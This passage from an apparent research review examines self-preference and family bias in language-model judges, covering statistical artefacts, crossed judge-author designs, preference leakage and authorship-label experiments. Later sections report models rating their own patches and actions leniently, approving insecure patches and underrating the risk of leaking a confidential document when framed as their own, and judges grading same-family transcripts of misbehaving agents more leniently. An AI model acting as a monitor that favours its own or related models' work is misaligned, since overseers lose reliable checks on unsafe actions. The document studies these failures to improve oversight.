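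A lower bias score doesn't necessarily mean a fairer judge, because less consistent verdicts can also lower the score. If a judge's consistency drops from 87% to 60% while it keeps picking its own answer in 85% of its consistent verdicts, its bias score falls by about 31%, from 0.30 to 0.21. Yang and colleagues found that the judges remained about as accurate on the obvious pairs, which makes a large drop in consistency across all pairs unlikely, but consistency could still have fallen on the close ones.

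### Equal scores with unequal quality

The other weakness is that the answers are matched using benchmark scores that contain errors. As a result, when answers from a stronger and a weaker model have the same score, the stronger model's answers are better on average.

Suppose one model's answers average 8.5 points, another's average 8.0, and one answer from each scores 8.25. That score is below the stronger model's average, so its answer is more likely to have been scored too low than too high. The same score is above the weaker model's average, so that model's answer is more likely to have been scored too high.

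To work out the size of the effect, treat each measured score X as true quality plus random error. The reliability R is the share of the variation in a model's scores that reflects real differences between its answers. If both quality and error follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of an answer's quality lies between its score and its model's average, μ:

expected quality = R × X + (1 − R) × μ

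When two answers have the same score and the scores are equally reliable for both models, the first term cancels in the subtraction:

expected gap = (1 − R) × (μ of the stronger model − μ of the weaker model)

With a reliability of 0.66, the gap is 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17 points. In the example, the stronger model's answer has an expected quality of about 8.34 and the weaker model's about 8.17. Averaging two scorers gives a reliability of 0.66 if their scores correlate at about 0.49.

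Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, derive the same product for children's test scores. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 105 children whose ability never changed between two tests. Among children with equal first scores, a trait associated with ability still predicted improvement in more than 98% of the datasets. The false effect averaged 0.20, the value the formula gives when the true association is 0.4 and error makes up half of the remaining variation in scores.

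A stricter definition of "equal" doesn't solve the problem, since the derivation already assumes identical scores. Yang and colleagues varied the permitted difference from 0 to 0.75 points, and LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias stayed between 0.266 and 0.336. The bias persisted at every cut-off they tested, but all the versions rely on the same noisy scores.

Noise probably doesn't explain LongCat-Flash-Chat's measured bias. That judge picked the better answer in 87% of obvious pairs and its own answer in about 85% of its consistent verdicts on "equal" pairs. For quality alone to explain this preference, the hidden quality differences in the "equal" pairs would have to be almost as easy to see as those in the obvious pairs. Smaller scores, such as Qwen3-235B's +0.090, are less certain evidence of bias. Noise also makes weak models look biased against themselves, which may have contributed to the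 negative scores of Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B. But it can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers scored well, had the most negative score. If noise were the main cause of the results, bias would also rise clearly with the quality of a model's answers, but it did not.

Matching answers on expected quality instead of the raw score can reduce the problem. In the example, the fair match for the stronger model's 8.25 is a weaker model's answer with a score of 8.51. The two scores differ by 0.26 points, so the original rule would have rejected this pair. *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment* (Wasserman, Hansen and Elliott, 2025) presents a related method for comparing schools, which balances the groups on their students' estimated true scores. The method reduced bias more than methods that ignore measurement error.

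Researchers can also test whether the paired answers still differ in quality. Eriksson and Häggström recommend a check that relies on two measurements taken when nothing should have changed. Here, researchers would match the answers on one set of scores, then compare the matched pairs on a second set from different scorers. If the judge's own answers score higher in the second set, the pairs were not equal. Rerunning the same two benchmark judges wouldn't work because they would repeat many of their errors.

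### Matching on blind human ratings

Better statistics can't remove a bias that both benchmark judges share. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overrate a certain style, the test will pair answers in that style with rivals that are actually better. A judge that writes in that style and correctly prefers the rivals will then look biased against itself. This might have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues kept the benchmark judges' model families out of the 20 models tested to avoid family bias, but two of the 20 were Gemma models, which, like Gemini, come from Google. If Gemini overrated the Gemma models' answers, the test understated their self-preference.

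Ratings from people who don't know who wrote each answer would remove this dependence on other models' preferences. Yang and colleagues estimate that human scores for all 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $77.81 for the two benchmark judges. This assumes three raters per answer and two to three minutes per rating, which comes to 200 to 300 hours of work, paid at $25 an hour. At the same speed, specialists rating medical answers at $150 an hour would cost $30,000 to $45,000, but checking a long clinical answer properly takes more than three minutes.

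Human scores can be noisy too. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the average of three raters had a reliability of about 0.54. At that reliability, the leftover gap in the example would be 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23 points, more than the 0.17 from the model-made scores.

For an audit of a single judge, it may be better to have models find the close pairs and experts compare only those, blind and in random order. With 300 pairs, three experts per pair and five minutes per comparison, this takes 75 hours, or $11,250 at the specialist rate. The pairs don't need to be exactly equal in quality, because the auditor can measure how far the judge's win rate exceeds the experts'.

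Close pairs also make the excess less sensitive to the experts' mistakes. In the earlier example, where the judge's answers should have won 95% of the time, a 10% error rate among voters created a false excess of 9 points. If the answers should win 55% of the time, the same error rate lowers their measured win rate to 54%, a false excess of 1 point.

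## Crossing judges with authors to detect family bias

Matching answers by quality requires accurate quality scores. A crossed design largely avoids that requirement by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge, as Ansari and colleagues did with their medical answers. A judge from each model family grades answers from every family, and the grades go into a table with a row for each judge and a column for each author. The diagonal cells contain each judge's grades for its own family.

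Suppose three families compete in pairs and all three judges are perfectly fair. Each cell shows how often the author wins:

| | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Judge B | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Judge C | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Along the rows, judge A seems to favour its own family (70%, compared with an average of 40% for the others), and judge C seems biased against its own (30%, compared with 60%). Both differences come from the quality of the answers. Down the columns, each author gets the same result from every judge.

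### Four families of open models

Awuni and colleagues used this design with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, all open models from 2024. For each of 194 prompts, four judges compared all six pairs of authors in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each pair's score is the average over the two orders, so an answer that wins in only one order gets half a point. No judge graded its own outputs, so the study measures family bias, not self-preference.

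| Family | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges | Difference down the column | Difference along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 points | about 6 points |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 points | about 6 points |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other three judges gave them only 0.421. This bias doesn't show along the Yi judge's row because Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, and its own judge raised them almost to the 0.501 it gave the other families' answers on average. The row has the opposite problem for Qwen, whose judge seems by far the most biased. More than half of that difference disappears when the judges' scores for Qwen's answers are compared down the column, because every judge rated those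 answers highly.

The row comparison fails for a simple reason. Each comparison has one point to share out, so the four scores in a judge's row always add up to 2. The average for the other three families is therefore fixed once we know the judge's score for its own:

row difference = own score − (2 − own score) / 3 = (4 × own score − 2) / 3

This is just the raw win rate on a different scale, and it has the weakness described in the first section. Across the four families, the correlation with the authors' estimated ability was 0.95 for the row differences and −0.24 for the column differences.

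Both methods give an average lift of 6.7 points because the effects of quality cancel out across the four families. The row comparison gives the correct overall bias but attributes it to the wrong judges.

A lift of 6.7 points also overstates how far these judges depart from an impartial one, because the other three judges favour their own families too and so score everyone else lower. If every judge adds the same bonus to its own family, an author loses that bonus in one of its three match-ups under each unrelated judge. The measured lift is then 4/3 of the bonus, which puts the bonus at about 5 points.

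### Did the answers deserve the extra support?

Awuni and colleagues also collected human labels. Three researchers with graduate training in language processing compared 400 pairs without knowing who wrote the answers. One of them failed quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. A regression on 248 of these pairs estimated how much a shared family raised a judge's support for an answer. The coefficient was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them. (A coefficient of 0.370 multiplies the odds by about 1.45.)

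Adding the human labels could hardly have lowered the coefficient, so its slight rise is little evidence against quality as the explanation. All four judges graded every pair, and for each answer exactly one of the four came from the author's family. The human label is the same for all four judges, so it is uncorrelated with whether a judge is related to the author. Adding it to an ordinary linear regression would leave the coefficient unchanged, while adding a useful predictor to a logistic model like this one tends to raise the coefficient slightly. The crossed design had already removed average differences in quality, and inaccurate labels would have given much the same result.

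The human labels could help show whether the Yi judge is biased toward Yi's answers or detects real merits in them that the other judges miss. If it detects real merits, its verdicts on those answers should match the labels more often than the other judges' verdicts do. If it is biased, it should wrongly favor Yi's answers more often than the other judges do. The test would be rough, because there are only 248 pairs, spread over six match-ups.

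### Familiarity as an explanation

A judge may favour answers from its own model family because their text is more predictable to it. Awuni and colleagues had each judge calculate the probability of every answer. The average log probability per word piece was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, so word pieces in same-family answers were about twice as probable on average. When they added this average to a regression with controls for quality, style and length, the coefficient for a shared family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, the 61% reduction mentioned earlier.

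Familiarity differs from judge to judge, unlike a human label, so it can account for a preference that only the related judge has. But the drop doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Related models learn from similar data, which could separately make a text predictable to a judge and make the judge prefer its style or content. Adding familiarity to the model would then shrink the coefficient substantially even if familiarity itself had no effect. Coefficients in logistic models can also change when a variable is added even if it explains none of the original effect, so the 61% is not the share of the bias that familiarity causes.

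An experiment would need to vary how predictable answers are while keeping their quality the same. Either way, familiarity can't fully explain author-related bias, because Chae and colleagues found that scores shift when only the stated author changes.

### How far the result generalises

Position bias probably hides some of the family bias in this study. The judges changed their verdict when the answers were swapped in 55.4% of pairs, and each of these pairs counts as a tie. For the Gemma judge, the rate was 78.8%. Random guessing would change the verdict only half the time, so Gemma must have been following position. Choosing the first answer about 88% of the time would produce its rate. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the consistent verdicts, the lift rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points, but those verdicts come disproportionately from judges less affected by order and from pairs with a clearer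 winner.

The size of the effect also depends on the judges and the analysis. The lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 versions of the analysis, and removing the Qwen judge lowered the main estimate to 3.7 points. All of these estimates are positive, but they come from only four families. Four judges can be matched with four authors in just 24 ways, so even if the true matching gives the largest lift, chance would produce that result about 4% of the time.

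Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a study by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between descriptions of products, papers and films written by people and by the same five models. A regression on the individual trials showed a highly significant preference for a judge's own descriptions. But the cells of the judge-by-author table varied about four times as much as random sampling of the trials would predict, so the large number of trials made the evidence look stronger than it was. The preference was only 1.9 points, and when Żatuchin compared the true matching of judges to authors with all 120 possible matchings, he found that it could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

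The study would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points. It found no sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured each other, but they were its only pair of models from the same developer, and one pair is too few to settle the question. Every model judge strongly preferred model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time.

Adding model families makes bias easier to detect than adding trials does. Żatuchin estimates that a table of five models needs about 3,000 trials per cell to have an 85% chance of detecting a 5-point preference. A table of eight models needs only 200 per cell, which reduces the total from 75,000 trials to 12,800.

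### When judges give scores

Comparing judges down a column works for pairwise contests because every judge has the same number of points to give out. With scores, one judge may simply be more generous. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a Gemini 3.1 judge gave descriptions by a Gemini-based agent 0.67, while a GPT-5.4 judge gave them 0.60. That looks like family bias, but the Gemini judge was even more generous to the GPT-based agent, giving it 0.58 when the GPT judge gave it 0.48. Adding the two own-family differences removes the generosity:

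(0.67 − 0.60) + (0.48 − 0.58) = −0.03

So the descriptions show no family bias. On a second measure, task accuracy, the same sum is (0.90 − 0.85) + (0.73 − 0.67) = 0.11, so each judge slightly favored its own family. An auditor can't tell from the sum how much each judge contributed. With more judges and authors, an auditor can use each judge's scores for unrelated models to estimate how leniently it scores, as the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues does.

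Other small comparisons are also mixed. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) found that two judges each scored answers from their own vendor's models relatively higher, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave a model from its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower.

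### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different developers can also resemble each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong ones. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa but uses the models' probabilities. To get the observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add these products up, and average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and each question has n options, then

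chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

For example, two models that are each right 60% of the time on ten-option questions would agree on about 38% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, their CAPA is (0.65 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.44.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure the models' accuracy and similarity to one another. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all nine were significant. For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers by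 its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B but 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

A judge can produce this result without recognising anyone's style. Suppose it solves each question itself and passes any answer that matches its own. Two authors who are both right 60% of the time could then have pass rates of 65% and 45%, because their answers match the judge's at those rates. Giving the judge a correct reference answer would largely fix this, but hiding the authors' names or rewriting their answers in a neutral style would not.

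Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, used two indices to measure shared mistakes among 18 models from six families. The first measures how much more often two models fail the same question than its difficulty predicts, with extra weight on easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising. The second measures how much more often they choose the same wrong option than that option's general appeal predicts. The researchers calculated both indices on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, then had three judges grade answers to 1,000 questions about law and business.

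Judges tended to over-endorse models that shared more of their mistakes. The correlations were 0.51 and 0.52 for the two indices, and 0.44 and 0.46 when Kuai and colleagues applied the same indices to maths problems. However, the first index depends heavily on the extra weight for easy questions. Without that weight, the correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.03.

Their measure of over-endorsement also depends on author quality, because it compares the share of a model's passed answers that are correct with the judge's overall share. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If one author is right 80% of the time and another 40%, then 92% of the first author's passed answers are correct, but only 67% of the second's. The judge appears to over-endorse the weaker author even though it treats both alike. Weak models also have more mistakes to share, which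 could produce part of the correlation. Comparing how often a judge passes each author's wrong answers, as Pombal and colleagues did with rubrics, would avoid this problem.

### Judges that grade their own students

Developers often train models on text written by other models, so a model from one developer may have learned its style from another developer's model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour their "students", meaning models trained on the judges' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers, and had the teachers judge contests between the students.

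For each student, they take its win rate under its own teacher and its average win rate under the two teachers involved:

leakage score = average over both students of (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

If each student wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The actual scores were:

| Teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
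|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores compare judges on the same answers, so one student's higher quality can't explain them. But they don't show which teacher is biased, because a win for one student is a loss for the other. If Gemini favours its student by 20 points and GPT-4o favours neither, the score is about 21%, almost the same as when each favours its own by 10 points. All the large scores involve Gemini, perhaps because only Gemini favours its students, or because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences that differ from Gemini's.

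Li and colleagues varied the relationship between the judge and the source of the training data, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same developer but a different series | 2.8% |

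The preference was therefore almost as strong after a second generation of training. The last figure is harder to interpret because the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. If they were less consistent, their scores would be closer to zero whatever their preferences.

Leakage increased with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It also depended on how the student learned. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for training, instead of writing them, the score was 5.2%.

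The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students evidently picked up distinctive features from their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pairing, from 17.5% to 9.0%, but lowered it only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is therefore not enough to test for this bias.

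Leakage may be small in some settings. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 1,000 to 3,800 examples of dental coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5. They checked whether a Claude judge gave relatively higher scores as the amount of Claude-written training data increased, and found no bias by their criterion. The test used only 200 scenarios and had no expert grades, so it could have missed a small effect.

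### Choosing an independent judge

Choosing a candidate from a different developer is thus only a first step. An auditor should also find out which models supplied the candidate's training data, though developers often don't disclose this. Error overlap is easier to check, because the auditor can give the judge and the candidate questions with known solutions and count how often they make the same mistake.

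A judge from another family can still help. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model reviewed the verdicts of Qwen2.5 72B under four types of misleading cue, such as an appeal to authority. A reviewer from another family did better than one from the Qwen family on three of the four, but the best reviewer depended on the type of cue.

If one judge on a panel of four gives its own family a bonus of 5 points, averaging the four judges' scores reduces the bonus to 1.25 points. When each competing family has one judge on the panel, every competitor gets a similar bonus. A competitor whose family has no judge on the panel is at a disadvantage. Removing the related judges from each contest avoids this, as long as the auditor accounts for differences in how high the remaining judges tend to score.

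The choice of panel can change many results. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one judge from the same model family as one candidate disagreed with the balanced panel of four in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements must come from position bias and ordinary differences between judges.

Mixing developers does much less about shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold labels were majority votes of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a standard formula, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

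effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Errors were only slightly more similar within families than between them, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges. Some items were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

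Newer models may be even less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Goel and colleagues similarly found that, among 130 earlier models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers.

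Greater independence doesn't always produce better verdicts. A panel of 11 that combined six frontier models with five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

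Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that shared mistakes with the candidate or with each other. With this weighting, their three-judge panel was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a simple majority. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone achieved 88.1%, so nearly all the improvement came from relying more on the better judges.

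## Hiding, changing or implying the author

A judge may favour an answer because of its text or because of what the prompt implies about who wrote it. An authorship ablation separates the two by hiding, changing or swapping the author while keeping everything else as fixed as possible. If the same text gets a higher score under one name than under another, quality can't explain the difference. There are several versions:

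| Version | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| No label | The answer alone |
| True label | The answer with its real author |
| False label | The answer with a different author |
| Disguised style | A reworded answer with the same content |
| Implied authorship | The answer as part of the judge's own side of the conversation |

Researchers can change the judge's identity instead of the author's. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models were told either their true identity or that they were a rival model. The paper concludes that self-preference depends on which model the judge identifies as, but it measured associations between model names and words such as "good" and did not measure grades.

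### Rating work that has no writing style

Removing the author's name leaves the author's style in place, so Chae and colleagues used outputs that contained none of the models' own writing. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. They asked each model 30 times to pick the 20 most useful constraints for a single story. The selections differed only in which sentences they contained, but a simple classifier could still identify which model made 50.7% of them, compared with 10% by chance.

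The ten models then rated all 300 selections without labels. They used 7-point scales for originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story is worth telling) and dimensionality (how much the constraints depend on one another). Seven rated their own selections higher on average than other models'. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, but most other judges also rated these two models' selections highly. At the other extreme, Qwen3.6-35B rated its own selections 0.90 points lower than other models'.

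To adjust for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that accounts for how severe each judge is and how good each model's selections are. After the adjustment, the estimated self-preference averaged 0.18 points. When they removed two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the estimate fell to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

Those two judges had given at least 81% of their ratings on each scale to two neighbouring scores. A judge like that can look biased without favouring anyone. Suppose it gives every selection a 6, while the other judges rate its own selections one point below average. The regression predicts that it will give its own selections a 5, so the 6 looks like self-preference.

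Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is near zero. In another version of the analysis, Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the bias differ between them. The average was no longer significant, but the judges' individual biases had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Some judges may favour their own selections while others mark theirs down, so an auditor who relies on one judge needs an estimate for that judge. The result may also not carry over to ordinary text, where a judge can respond to a familiar style.

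### The same work under two labels

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues separated the true source from the stated one. For each judge, they made 40 pairs of one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge had rated the two almost equally in the blind test, within 0.25 points on average and within 1 point on each scale. It then rated every selection on its own, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with a label that attributed it to "another language model". This gives a 2×2 table of average scores:

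| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |
| Effect of the true source | 0.01 | 0.02 | |

The label changed scores by more than 0.4 points regardless of who made the selection. Its effect was 0.57 points on dimensionality, 0.53 on originality, 0.32 on tellability and 0.29 on coherence.

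The true source made almost no difference, but this was largely guaranteed by using pairs that the judge had rated equally. Choosing such pairs removes differences in quality, and it also removes any blind preference the judge has for its own work. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the label, and only the blind test can show whether a judge favours its own unlabelled work.

Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, raised its scores by 0.30 points for the "own" label and lowered them by 0.34 for the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores (by 0.28), and GPT-5.5 only lowered them (by 0.34). So a prompt that introduces an answer as another model's work can lower the answer's score, even if it doesn't name the model.

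Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. The judge may give lower feasibility scores to proposals it rates as more novel, which would explain the drop.

### Real model names

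Anonymous labels avoid the reputation that real names carry. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write short blog posts for the same ten titles. The same three models then chose the best post for each title and rated all 30 posts, first without labels, then with true labels and with each of two sets of false labels.

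Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% with true labels and 51.4% when they carried the Claude label. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60.0% with true labels and 18.5% when they carried the Gemini label. The results with false labels suggest that both judges rated the name Claude above the name Gemini. Comparing only true labels with no labels would instead suggest that Claude favours itself and Gemini doesn't.

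The labels changed vote shares by up to 50 percentage points but ratings by no more than 12, because a small change in a rating can decide a close contest. The percentages are imprecise because there were only ten titles.

Anthropic runs a similar test because it often uses Claude models to review the transcripts of other Claude models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes giving a judge transcripts of an AI agent, some of which include unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. The prompt attributes each transcript to either Claude or another frontier model, but all of them were produced by a small Claude model that is not among the judges.

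Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the label was Claude, especially after a reminder that it was Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports no measurable bias in that model, compared with up to 0.4 points for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a clear but small bias of 0.1 points. These results are reassuring about labels, but Anthropic kept the judges from grading their own work, so the test doesn't show how they grade work they recognise as theirs.

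### Disguising the text

Removing the author label doesn't hide authorship from a judge that recognises its own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide it by changing the text. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and each answer came with a short written justification. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

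Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose that answer. For example, Mistral Small picked its own wrong answer 73% of the time before the change and 66% after. Three other judges, added as a check, each improved by about 3 points.

Mahbub and Feng found little sign that the synonyms had made the answers worse. Human raters compared 500 answers with their edited versions, with five raters per pair, and showed no preference for the originals. Judges also reacted much less to the same edits when both answers came from other models.

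It's less clear that the edits worked by preventing recognition. In the wrong-answer cases, judges were more likely to choose answers that they identified as their own (correlation of 0.63). But among the four added judges, the edits reduced self-recognition by only 1 to 3 points. Mistral Small, which improved the most, had correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the edits. The edits may also affect something that a direct question about authorship doesn't measure, such as how familiar the text is to the judge.

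An edit that makes a judge less favourable to its own answers can also make it reject those that are correct. Mahbub and Feng found that, when they included cases where the judge's own answer was right, the edits raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. A strong model's own answers are correct more often, so the edits could easily make its judgements less accurate overall.

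Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it increased, and so did self-recognition. They argue that once both answers sound alike, the judge picks the one whose conclusion it agrees with. Rewriting can't hide that conclusion without changing the answer.

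Style still mattered, at least for the stronger models. Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct choice with a justification written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with one written by the rival. This made the three stronger judges more likely to pick the correct choice, but not the two weaker ones. Roytburg and colleagues found a similar split when they applied their substitute-answer control to these comparisons. Llama 4 Scout scored its own wrong answers 6 to 8 points higher than the substitutes, while the two small judges scored theirs lower.

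Disguising code also made one of two Llama judges more accurate. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle wrong programs that the judges had written, and kept only the versions that produced the same output as the originals. When the judges compared these with correct programs by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 39% to 50%, but Llama 3.1 70B's stayed at 37%.

### Authorship implied by the conversation

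A chat model receives a conversation divided into turns, some from the user and some from the model. Text in one of the model's own turns therefore appears as something it has already written, even if nobody says so. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this changes how ten models rate their own actions, using three formats:

- **Baseline:** a new conversation, in which the user presents the action and asks for a rating.
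- **Previous turn:** the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

In one task, the action was a patch for a real software problem, and the project's tests determined whether it worked. Khullar and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

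When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Trouble recognising certain bugs can't explain the fall, because it would affect the baseline too.

This fall in AUROC can let many more failing patches through. Suppose the ratings of working and failing patches follow bell curves of the same width, and a developer sets a threshold that passes 95% of working patches. That threshold rejects 95% of failing patches at an AUROC of 0.99, but only 54% to 63% at an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.92.

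Like Spearman correlation, the AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. It fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. A threshold chosen in the baseline format would therefore accept more failing patches than before and reject about as many working ones.

Khullar and colleagues found similar shifts in risk ratings. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the format implied that they had written it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format and 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

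The format alone doesn't explain these results. Khullar and colleagues also had each model rate other models' patches presented as its own. The increase over the baseline was largest when the model had actually written the patch, and it often vanished when another model had.

In an on-policy test, the judge grades what it has just produced, while in an off-policy test it grades fixed examples from elsewhere, even if the format presents them as its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both formats that implied Sonnet had written them, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated them. This comparison changes the judge as well as the relationship between judge and author, so the gap isn't purely an effect of being on-policy. The ratings that models gave to one another's patches are better evidence.

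Off-policy tests sometimes show bias too. Models underestimated the risk of some fixed computer-use scenarios when the format presented the actions as their own. On a set of fixed essays, however, seven of the ten models gave lower scores on average when an essay appeared to be theirs. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B. A test on fixed examples can therefore show bias in the wrong direction.

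### Why did explicit labels matter in only one study?

Khullar and colleagues also tried stating the author explicitly in the baseline format. A judge's average ratings of insecure patches typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patches to that judge, to another model or to nobody. They conclude that the wording has little effect, whereas Chae and colleagues found that it shifted every judge's scores.

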